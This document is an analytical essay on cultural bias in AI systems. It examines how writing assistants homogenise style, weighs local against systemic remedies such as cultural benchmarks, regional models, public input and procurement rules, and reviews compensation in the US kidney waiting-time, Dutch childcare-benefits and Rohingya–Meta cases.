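The feedback premise is that people who write with a model's help drift towards its style, their text ends up on the web, and the next model learns from it. If this loop is strong, fixing the current model won't remove the influence it has already had on the text used to train the next one.

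Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how AI suggestions affect writers in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

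| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American pieces (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often software identified the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the email only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |

AI moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than it moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing. Better grammar doesn't explain this, because the number of errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

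The suggestions seem to have affected how Indians wrote more than what they wrote about. Few switched to Christmas, but their descriptions of Indian festivals became more generic. One piece about Diwali written without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. A piece written with AI called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

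The fall from 54% (13 of 24 people) to 44% (16 of 36) could easily be chance in so small a sample. The statistical tests of similarity also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent evidence, though the essays came from a few dozen writers, so the result is less certain than it appears. Some of the convergence was general, because AI also made essays within each country more alike. The suggestions also helped Indian participants finish 35% faster, and someone writing to an American employer might want to sound more American.

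The study ends with the writers and doesn't follow their text into a later model. A simple calculation shows how much would depend on the people who still write unaided. Suppose half of unaided essays about Diwali mention worship. Suppose also that assisted essays mention it only 80% as often as the text the model learned from. If a is the share of people who use the assistant, then in each round:

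new share = (1 − a) × 50% + a × 80% × old share

If half of writers use the assistant, mentions of worship fall from 50% to 45% in the first round and level off near 42%. If 90% use it, mentions fall to 41% in the first round and level off near 18%. On these assumptions, the loop makes the local detail less common but doesn't eliminate it. Mentions could fall further if unaided writers also began to copy what they read.

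Text without a human author was in the training data before chatbots became common. C4 dates from 2019, and the native speakers who read its AAVE pages thought that 70% of those unlikely to be by a native speaker had no human author. But this doesn't show that such text has made later models more biased.

A deployer could also weaken the loop at its start. GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. People usually can't instruct a model built into an email program, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, but the company that makes the program could tell the model the user's country or let users choose a style. This local fix would probably help that program's users, but it would be incomplete because other programs would go on producing the same text.

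### Institutions make the choices

Someone has to decide which text to filter out, who rates the answers and whether suggestions are on by default. In Special Publication 1270 (2022), Schwartz and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divide bias in AI into three kinds. Statistical and computational bias comes from sources such as unrepresentative data. Human bias comes from how people think, including how they read a system's output. Systemic bias comes from the procedures and practices of institutions. They compare bias in AI to an iceberg, with computational bias as the visible tip. They use "systemic" only for what institutions do.

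Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five traps for engineers who treat fairness as a property of software alone. Each applies to cultural bias:

- **Framing:** leaving out the people around the model, for example by testing an interview-scoring tool without checking what recruiters do with the scores.
- **Portability:** assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another. Lucas and colleagues apply this to safety filters designed for English.
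- **Formalism:** reducing fairness to a formula, such as an even split among 12 cultures.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a system changes the people who use it, as when callers disguise their accents.
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the answer must be technology, when a bank could put more staff on the phones.

India illustrates the portability trap. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers and activists who work with marginalised Indian communities. They found that data often misrepresent people there. For instance, families may share one phone, so what looks like one person's record can combine data from several people, and people without phones don't appear at all. They also argue that fairness methods developed in the West rest on assumptions about data, institutions and social divisions that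 may not hold in India, where a test built around race would miss caste. Collecting more phone data would not solve either problem.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young explains how harm can arise without an obvious culprit. She describes Sandy, a working mother who has to leave her flat when a developer buys the building. Sandy can't find an affordable flat near her job, and when she finds one further away she can't pay the deposit. She faces homelessness, although nobody she has dealt with has broken a rule or treated her especially badly. Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people pursue their own aims within accepted rules and together leave some groups at risk of deprivation.

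Screening at pymetrics had a similar structure. An employer picked some successful employees, the vendor trained a model to find applicants who played its games as those employees did, and a busy manager looked only at the recommended candidates. Each step had an ordinary business reason. But if the chosen employees came mainly from one group, the model could learn that group's habits of play and favour applicants who shared them.

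Incentives also affect which problems get attention. Lucas and colleagues classified 189 of the 207 safety studies in their review as English-only or English-dominant. They argue that development teams will rationally underinvest in less common languages unless safety in those languages becomes a core requirement.

Institutions can also undo a working fix, as British police did when they lowered their facial recognition threshold again to get more leads. Or they can let a stopgap become permanent, as Google did with its "gorilla" block. Both cases concern race, but the pressures behind them also apply to a speech recognition tool that makes errors with an accent.

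However, if a bias comes from an institution's choices, a specific person can often reverse those choices. Twitter removed its photo crop without the rest of the industry having to change. The premise therefore shows that a technical fix may not last if the institution still gains from the old behaviour, but not that every local fix will fail.

### The case for local fixes

Local fixes are usually much faster. Chu, Wang and Huang of the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom retrained Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's public safety filters, on about 16,000 prompts, most of them real prompts from Taiwan. The training ran on a single workstation. The new filter's false-alarm rate was 3.7 percentage points (94.9%) lower than that of the strongest alternative, which implies that it flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts, compared with about 3.9%. They held back their test prompts from the same pool as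 the training data, with labels based on the same rules, which favours their own filter. But even a much smaller gain would matter to someone in Taipei whose ordinary slang the old filter blocked.

Small, targeted changes can sometimes help several languages at once. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that finds the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in each language and adjusts only those. Changing about 3% of the model's parameters made it safer in all ten languages tested and preserved its general abilities.

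The results of a local fix are also easier to measure. A bank can compare callers who get the new version with callers who don't, but a reform of the whole industry leaves no comparison group. If bias fell over five years, the reform, better models and public pressure could all have contributed.

Finally, someone can be held accountable for a local fix. The pymetrics disparities were heavily concentrated. Bommasani and colleagues report that 23.3% of positions accounted for 80% of the Black applications affected. If that percentage refers to the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, it comes to about 19 positions. A vendor could assign those 19 models to named engineers and set a deadline for results.

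Calling a bias systemic can let each party shift the blame. The vendor can blame the employer's choice of staff, the employer can blame the vendor's model, and both can blame society. Young expected this problem and argued that, among people who share responsibility for a structure, those who have more power over it or benefit more from it should do more to change it. By that standard, a vendor with 156 clients has a much larger duty than a recruiter who uses its scores.

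Young also wanted responsibility to focus on future change instead of past blame. Martha Nussbaum, in the foreword to Young's book, objects that this lets people off too easily. If they fail to act this year, they have a new duty to act next year but are never guilty of the failure. This is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on Young's account to get AI companies to act, because a company could keep accepting its share of responsibility without ever repairing its models.

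### Failure or incompleteness?

The strongest evidence that local fixes fail comes from cases where the original cause remained and acted again. The police threshold is the clearest case, because the fix worked until the institution reversed it. In another case, disparities returned after debiasing at pymetrics, although nobody has shown why. The values that reward models inherit suggest a third way local fixes could fail, but the evidence so far comes only from the laboratory and concerns values that don't correspond to national cultures.

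The evidence on shared models and feedback loops mostly shows that local fixes are incomplete. An employer who replaces a biased tool helps its own applicants, whatever other employers do. A writing assistant that improves its suggestions for Indian users helps those users even if no rival does the same. To show that such fixes fail, critics would need evidence that the shared model or the feedback loop cancels the benefit for the same people, and the studies of pymetrics and of Indian writers don't provide it.

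The need for systemic change is a poor reason to delay a local repair. The two can compete for money and staff, and a company may be tempted to stop after the cheaper one. But a bank whose speech recognition system mishears Scottish customers doesn't have to wait for better pretraining data. A deployer can also soften the British and American default in everyday advice for its own users, but that default will keep appearing in new products until developers change something those products share.

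## What would a systemic remedy change?

AI products share tests, base models and written rules of behaviour, and buyers mostly accept them as they come. The main proposals for systemic change target these four things:

| Proposal | Who acts | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community-built tests | Developers or universities, with local experts | What developers measure and try to improve | Experts' time, and new questions once the old ones leak |
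| Regional models | Governments, local companies, universities | Which model local products run on | Data and computing power, again and again as rivals improve |
| A public say | Developers, or bodies independent of them | The rules a model learns to follow | Recruitment, deliberation, and some of the developer's control |
| Buying rules | Public bodies and large companies | What a vendor must show before a sale | Testing, and possibly fewer bidders |

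### Tests built with the people concerned

India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, and about a billion Indians do not use English as their main language. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of Indian culture and everyday life that the company built with 261 experts from across the country. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on ten subjects such as food, law and religion. OpenAI built and marks it like this:

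1. An expert writes a difficult question in their own language, an ideal answer and a list of marking criteria, each worth a number of points.
2. OpenAI puts the question to its strongest models, which were then GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5. It keeps the question only if most of them fail.
3. Other experts review the question and its criteria.
4. When a model takes the test, an AI grader checks which criteria its answer meets. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the answer meets the first and last, it scores 70%.

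AI graders often miss local errors, but here the grader has much less to judge because the experts have already written down what a good answer must contain.

When IndQA launched, GPT-5 scored 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, Grok 4 28.5%, GPT-4o 20.3% and GPT-4 Turbo 12.1%, according to the Indian exam-preparation site Adda247. These models are now old, and the scores were low by design because OpenAI had removed the questions its models could answer. OpenAI warns that this may put its own models at a disadvantage against rivals, and plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within one family of models.

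The filter kept many questions partly because GPT-4o got them wrong, so a new model of equal ability but with different weaknesses would score higher than GPT-4o on them. This selection may explain some of the rise from 20.3% to 34.9%. GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest even though it wasn't used in the filtering, which suggests that at least some of the progress was real.

In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't name any model that it changed because of IndQA. The improvements it reports happened before the test was published, and it says only that it looks forward to doing better in the future. OpenAI also chose the languages and decided which questions to keep. The test covers ten of India's 22 official languages and leaves out Urdu and Assamese, among others. The experts include a film actor with more than 750 credits and a chess grandmaster, who may describe everyday life differently from a farm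 worker.

IBM comes closer to connecting a test with a change in a model. In a company article, *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*, Sivaram reports that IBM researchers released MILU, a test covering 11 Indian languages, in 2024. IBM then trained its Granite 4.0 models on nearly 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Indian languages, and they beat comparable models on several tests, including a version of MILU. But IBM wrote both the test and the account of the result, and Sivaram doesn't say that low MILU scores led IBM to add the new training data.

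### What a very broad test can find

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a university-led project, extends well beyond India. Native speakers and regional associations helped collect more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, 32 of them African. Most come from school, university and professional exams. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the questions by how much the answer depends on place, and to translate them all into English.

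The table compares two of the categories. "Widely documented" facts concern a particular region but appear in major English reference works. "Locally held" facts, such as the name of a traditional instrument, appear mainly in local sources. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Widely documented, original language | Locally held, original language | Locally held, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
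| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 80.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
| Apertus-70B | 45.1% | 32.2% | 32.8% |

Testing only famous facts about Ghana would make a model look better than it is. Testing only the leading models' overall accuracy might do the same, because some facts are missing from all of them. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" when the models as a group do no better than chance in either language. They found that 13.6% of questions about regional facts are knowledge-dark. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria have the highest shares. A few of these questions may have wrong answer keys, but for the rest, someone has to supply the missing knowledge, because neither a better prompt nor another vendor will help.

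Exams are a convenient source, but their serious drawback is that a model could gain marks by learning a government's version of history. Some questions concern disputed events or political and religious positions, and the answer marked correct is the one the national curriculum accepts.

Tests like these would be stronger remedies if developers had to respond to the results. A body independent of the developer could run them and publish scores for each community before a model's release. The developer would then have to say what it will do about any score below an agreed level. IndQA has no such requirement, so OpenAI doesn't have to act on a poor result in Odia.

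### Regional and national models

A country can also replace foreign models with local ones, partly so that no company abroad can withdraw the model or change its defaults overnight. Results are mixed, however, on whether local models handle local culture better.

A French example supports systemic remedies. *MSQA* (2026) tests short factual answers using questions gathered in each language instead of translated from English. CroissantLLM, a model trained with an emphasis on French, got 13.1% right, while a general multilingual model of the same size from China's Qwen family got 3.6%. The comparison is fair because the models are the same size, but both are tiny, and CroissantLLM was still wrong 87% of the time.

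On values, neither the Arabic model Jais nor the Polish model Bielik showed a clear home advantage when researchers compared their answers with surveys.

Sarvam, India's best-known AI developer, illustrates how hard it is for a national model to compete. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Sarvam's largest model 18 points on its index of general ability. Open models of similar size scored between 22 and 33, although they use more of their weights to process each piece of text. Sarvam's previous model, which it built on a French one, scored 8. On Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language* page, the top five models for reasoning in Hindi all come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These tests don't measure cultural knowledge, but customers also need a model that can reason, for example when they want help with a tax form.

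Sarvam has done better on a narrow task. According to News Arena (2026), its document-reading model scored 84.3%, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini 3 Pro. A small developer can evidently lead where the global companies have paid little attention, without having to match them at everything.

Adapting someone else's model is cheaper than training one from scratch. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models, and those it classes as regionally adapted, for Arabic, Greek, Persian and Polish, all began as global models that their developers trained further on local text. AI Singapore took the same approach with its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia, as did the Chilean-led Latam-GPT project for Latin America. However, an adapted chatbot may inherit values from the model it was built on, as reward models can.

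*The Masked Advantage* also found that models generally handle English better, but nearly all access local facts more easily in the local language. The leading models in INCLUDE-2.0 were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate on regional facts in the original language than in English, though poor translations could account for some of the difference. Someone who asks a global model about Greek customs in Greek may therefore get part of the benefit a Greek model is supposed to offer.

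For now, improving American and Chinese models would reach far more Indians than building a local one. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) found that American and Chinese models do almost all of India's AI work, and that two of the 257 models on sale worldwide were built in India. A local institution with good data could train its own model and also license the data to global developers on its own terms.

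A national model could also favor one culture within its country. Customs vary within India, for example, and a model that defaulted to northern customs would impose them on the rest of the country. A government that pays for a model can tell its developer how to describe a border dispute or a minority religion. Speakers of a minority language could end up choosing between a foreign model with little information about them and a domestic one that misrepresents them. The case for regional models is strongest where several institutions share control and users can still choose another model.

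### A public say over how models behave

Developers write down how they want their models to behave, Anthropic in a constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. These documents shape answers in every country, so changing one is a systemic remedy. Both companies have asked members of the public what the documents should include.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 US adults | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the US |
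| Task | Vote on rules and propose new ones | Rank four answers to a request and explain why |
| Who decided what to adopt | Anthropic | OpenAI's internal review |
| Result | An experimental model trained on the public's rules | Several changes to the Model Spec |

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a constitution and fine-tuned a model to follow it. The public's constitution shared about half its values with the one Anthropic had written for its commercial model, Claude. Anthropic kept its own version for Claude, although it later added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights. Its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project,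 had presented the exercise as a pilot, and an American sample couldn't have revealed much about what people want in Lagos or Hanoi.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise by OpenAI, in which people and a model ranked the same answers, the model according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, chance alone would give 50%. The model had also learned from human preferences during training, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec matching people's preferences.

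Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI updated the Spec in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) credit the exercise with several improvements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included the guidelines on political content. According to the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, OpenAI put off requests for tailored political content and erotica.

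As a remedy for cultural bias, the exercise had two large gaps. Participants had to read English, which excluded most of the people English-centred models serve worst. OpenAI also looked for preferences that all participants shared, and left disagreement between them for later research. But cultural bias matters most where people from different cultures want different things. If 40 of the 1,000 participants lived in Kenya and all 40 rejected a rule that everyone else accepted, overall agreement would still be 96%.

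*Collective alignment* acknowledges that participants never saw the final proposals, and that a largely automated process may not be legitimate enough. It also says that OpenAI is less likely to accept changes to higher-priority rules in the Spec. So the public had the least influence over the rules that no user or deployer can override.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, goes further, objecting that a team in San Francisco determined Claude's values though Claude works in dozens of countries. It argues that a very thorough constitution makes matters worse, because it appears to settle questions that the public should still be debating. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues, by contrast, that a written rule gives outsiders something definite to question. OpenAI is right that people can't contest a rule they can't see. But reading a rule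 doesn't give people the power to change it, and in both exercises the company made the final decision.

Some proposals would move the decision elsewhere. The Citizens' Track on AI, a civil-society campaign, wants community assemblies to have a place in international AI governance. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a global citizens' assembly that neither AI companies nor national governments control. Landemore writes about how fast AI should develop, but a similar assembly could consider a model's default values. It would need interpreters, travel money and time, and companies could ignore its conclusions unless a law or contract bound them.

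AI might make participation cheaper. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents deliberated on behalf of 746 people. Most participants would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between that method and direct participation. In separate experiments, agents had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. This could disadvantage people who value brevity and compromise, so anyone using agents across cultures would have to limit how much an agent's manner affects the result.

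### Making cultural testing a condition of sale

A large buyer can change a vendor's model through its purchasing terms. The British bank with Scottish customers could require bidders to report the share of requests their assistant gets wrong for each accent group, on recordings the bidders have never seen. The contract could set a maximum gap between groups, require a new test after every update and let the bank leave if the vendor fails a test.

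Telling a 10% error rate from a 15% one takes about 680 calls per accent group, so testing four groups would take 2,720 calls. At three minutes per call, people would have to check 136 hours of audio. One bank might be unwilling to pay for this, but ten banks using the same standard could share the cost, and the vendor would have to satisfy all ten.

INCLUDE-2.0 shows why such rules should require separate results. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average but wasn't the top model in 36 of the 91 languages, though the difference was statistically clear in only eight of those. A single score per language can also hide differences between countries. Asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average with questions about Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average with questions about Panama and Uruguay.

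There is little direct evidence that a buying rule reduces cultural bias. The best-established precedent is Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act, which since 2001 has required federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. That model applies fairly well to accents and languages, where a buyer can count errors, but much less well to values, where a buyer would first have to decide which answers are right.

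A buyer that writes a rule about the values of AI systems can write its own values into that rule. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and cited an image generator that had changed the race of historical figures. The order concerns politics, race and sex more than culture, but a rule about cultural bias would carry the same danger.

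Existing standards are not enough. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a company can be certified without publishing an error rate for any accent. A stricter standard could also exclude good suppliers. If every bidder had to test its product for 40 cultures, a small company that makes an excellent speech recogniser for Welsh could not afford to compete. Buyers can avoid this by requiring tests only for the groups that will use the product.

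### When local norms conflict with human rights

All four proposals assume that a model should follow local norms more closely than it does now. Some local norms harm people, and the parties disagree about who should limit how far a model follows them.

OpenAI says local versions of its models may differ, but only within fixed limits. According to *Our approach to localization*, the "red-line principles" in its Model Spec apply to every deployment, including those arranged with governments under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI also promises to be open about what it changes. The *Model Spec* (2025) introduces these principles with a commitment to human safety and human rights, and they rule out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* is also concerned with human rights.

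Many governments claim more room for local values. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian states accepted that human rights are universal but held that national, cultural and religious backgrounds affect how they apply. A UN conference in Vienna later that year acknowledged those backgrounds but insisted that every state protect all human rights, whatever its cultural system. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", which lets the state decide what the local norm is. The argument in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* applies whichever side is right, because nobody elected a company to choose the principles it enforces worldwide, even if they are good ones.

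Many conflicts over cultural bias occur within a single society, though the dispute is often described as the West against everyone else. Suppose a woman in Bihar, in northern India, wants to marry a man from another caste. If she asks how her relatives might react, an honest answer requires knowledge of the local norm. If her father asks for help to stop the marriage, following that norm would mean helping him override her choice, which Indian law protects. Both belong to the local culture, so a model that treated the father's view as "Indian culture" would favor him over his daughter.

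This suggests a rule that doesn't require a model to rank cultures. The model can explain any norm and help people follow norms in their own lives, but it shouldn't help anyone violate another person's rights by imposing a norm on them. The rule is less useful where rights conflict or where societies that accept the same rights limit them differently. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States protects it as free speech, so a model that applied either country's law everywhere would be wrong in the other. On such questions, a developer can reasonably follow local law, as long as it tells users it is doing so.

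## What is owed to people already harmed, and what have they received?

Better tests, models and buying rules would protect future users, but they would not help an applicant whom a biased tool rejected last year. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, contain a widely used list of what such people may be owed. The official commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 25* lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punitive sanctions and the prevention of further harm. The principles don't bind companies by themselves.

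### Six remedies for one applicant

In a hypothetical case, Ngozi, a Nigerian accountant in Leeds, records her answers for a payroll job. The employer's speech recogniser mistranscribes them because of her accent, and a second program scores the faulty transcript 54, below the pass mark of 60. An accurate transcript would have scored 68. The employer interviews the four applicants who passed and hires one of them.

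| Remedy | What it could mean for Ngozi |
|---|---|
| Apology | The employer tells her that the software failed, not her English |
| Restitution | She gets the interview she should have had |
| Rehabilitation | The employer pays for career advice or counselling if the rejection set her back |
| Compensation | She receives money for the chance she lost |
| Sanction | A regulator fines the employer or the vendor |
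| Prevention | The employer stops using the tool until it works for Nigerian speakers |

Restitution means putting someone back, as far as possible, where they were before the harm. BSR (2021), an organisation that advises companies on human rights, gives the example of promoting a woman whose employer had passed her over because she was pregnant. Ngozi's claim is weaker because the tool deprived her of an interview, and she might not have got the job anyway. She would have been one of five candidates, so her chance was roughly one in five. If the job was worth £10,000 more to her than the work she found instead, a fair payment for the lost chance would be about 0.2 × £10,000 = £2,000.

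A fine would normally go to the state, and prevention would help only later Nigerian applicants. Ngozi might care most about the apology, especially if the rejection had convinced her that she spoke badly. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights holds that reparation "must take the views of those affected into account", so the employer should ask her what she wants.

Three large cases show what harmed people have received, though none is purely a case of cultural bias. The American kidney case involves race, the Dutch benefits case involves nationality, and the Rohingya case involves hatred of an ethnic and religious minority.

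### Kidney patients who got their waiting time back

In the United States, waiting time helps determine who on the national list gets a donated kidney. For adults, it starts when they begin dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood, or when they are on the list with an eGFR of 20 or below. The eGFR is an estimate, usually from a blood test, of how well the kidneys filter waste.

For years, common formulas raised this estimate for Black patients. A 2009 version multiplied it by 1.159. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9, and had to get sicker before any waiting time could start. The case applies well to any tool that turns recorded inputs into a score, even though the formula isn't AI.

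The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the list, banned race-based formulas in July 2022. In January 2023 it added a repair for Black patients whom the old formulas had delayed. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes the aim as giving them "the waiting time they would have had" with a race-neutral formula. Every kidney transplant programme had a year to do four things:

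1. Tell all the patients on its list about the policy.
2. Look for old test results that would have qualified a Black patient earlier without the race adjustment.
3. Send the evidence to OPTN, which then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back.
4. Confirm to OPTN that it had finished.

Patients didn't have to apply, or even know that a formula had delayed them. *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) shows that all 230 active programmes sent the confirmation. In that first year, 13,528 patients were credited with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 2,867 of them received a transplant, though some of those would have received a kidney anyway.

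By June 2025, 21,119 patients had had a total of 51,061 years of waiting time restored. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues that estimated the policy's effect from the trend in transplants before and after it began. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. It then declined slowly, but at the same pace as for everyone else, so the benefit wasn't necessarily fading.

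Simpler comparisons are less reliable. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared patients who joined the list in the year before the formula ban with those who joined in the year after. Black candidates' chance of getting a deceased-donor kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But the chance rose about as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, though they had no waiting time to recover.

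When one patient moves up a queue, the people behind them usually lose out. Black candidates made up 31% of those in Khazanchi's study. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the other candidates. The study found no significant change for the others. A growing supply probably helped, since total transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the formula ban to 54,621 in the two years after, according to Li.

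*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one hospital considered eligible under the policy, and only 109 gained waiting time. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to qualify. Of the rest, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died.

Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings gained waiting time in the first year, according to CU Anschutz. Many of the others had probably lost nothing, for example because they were already on dialysis when they first saw a specialist. But the formula may have delayed some of those specialist visits. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* explains that the race-based equations delayed referrals as well as listings. Because the policy corrected only the list, patients who never reached it received nothing.

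### Dutch parents and the €30,000 payment

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits they had already spent. It chose which claims to check using a risk model that considered, among other factors, whether the applicant was Dutch. Nationality is only a rough proxy for culture, and harsh rules caused much of the harm after the model had selected a family. The case is most useful as an example of what happens when an institution has to compensate tens of thousands of people at once.

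The government pays every parent it recognises as a victim at least €30,000. The figures in this table come from the finance ministry's answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

| | To the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Parents with a decision after a full assessment | Nearly 70,000 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Share who received exactly €30,000 after a full assessment | About 60% |
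| Average payment after a full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Total of these payments | Just over €1.7 billion |
| Total cost of the recovery operation | About €6.9 billion |
| Total budget, including later years | €11.3 billion |

The operation had therefore cost about €158,000 per recognised parent, nearly four times the average payment. The operation also deals with families' debts, further damages and practical support, so the difference isn't all overhead.

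Parents don't have to prove that the risk model discriminated against them. On one of the grounds for recognition, assessors look for five signs of unfair treatment, such as a benefit stopped without an individual assessment or cut over the slightest irregularity. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), lists all five, and none mentions nationality. This approach is sensible because the victims have never seen the model. It also means the €30,000 doesn't measure how much harm the model itself did.

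A flat sum let the government pay families before it had calculated each one's losses. But 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, failed the quick first check and were recognised only later, through the full assessment.

Some families lost a home or a business and need far more than €30,000. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed further damages, and the ministry expected the total to reach about 26,000. It wants to compensate all of them by the end of 2027. The original damages committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to do this, so the ministry is moving waiting parents to two newer routes. Parents can tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out a sum, or enter their losses themselves at an online desk called MijnHerstel.

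The online desk can make an offer in about a month, while SGH takes three times as long. Four in five parents still choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Both routes use the same principles, so many parents may choose SGH because they want a person to hear what happened to them, though some may just expect a larger sum. SGH closes about 300 claims a month and needs to close at least 675. Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) cites a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claim.

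Court orders haven't ended the delays. Judges set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them (79%). In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that penalty payments no longer gave the agency an effective incentive.

A dispute about overpayment arose the same month. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, which would be almost half of the total. The ministry calls this account incorrect and incomplete. It says its mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied, and that it could settle the question only by reassessing everyone. It has refused to do that and won't ask for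 any money back.

When records are this poor, an institution must either pay some people it didn't harm or turn away some it did. The Dutch government was right to risk overpaying, because the gaps were in its own files, not the parents'. But NRC's sources also say that the extra cases slowed help for the real victims.

Children were harmed as well as parents. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) reported the ruling to parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If other children can rely on it, the state could owe considerably more compensation.

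### Rohingya refugees and Meta

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. Four years later refugees brought claims in the United States and Britain against Facebook's owner, Meta, that could have cost it $150 billion. According to ITPro's *Facebook hit with $150 billion lawsuit over Myanmar hate speech*, they alleged that Facebook's algorithm had amplified posts calling the Rohingya animals and foreign invaders, and that the company had hired too few Burmese-speaking staff.

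Facebook's shortage of Burmese speakers is close to cultural bias, because it gave Burmese-speaking users less protection than users of other languages. The rest of the case is less similar, since Facebook's system ranked posts that people had written, and soldiers carried out the attacks.

Refugees also asked for much less. According to Amnesty International, Rohingya youth groups in the Bangladeshi camps asked the company to fund an education project, costing about $1 million, as a remedy. The company treated the request as one for charity and declined, saying that it didn't directly engage in philanthropic activities.

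The American claim has failed at every stage:

- In December 2022 a judge found that the complaint did not connect Facebook's platform to the plaintiff's injury, as Rohingya Khobor's *California Court Dismisses Rohingya Facebook Case* reports.
- A later ruling dismissed the case for good because the plaintiff had missed a two-year time limit, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*.
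- On 28 April 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because US law shields platforms from claims over what their users post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026).

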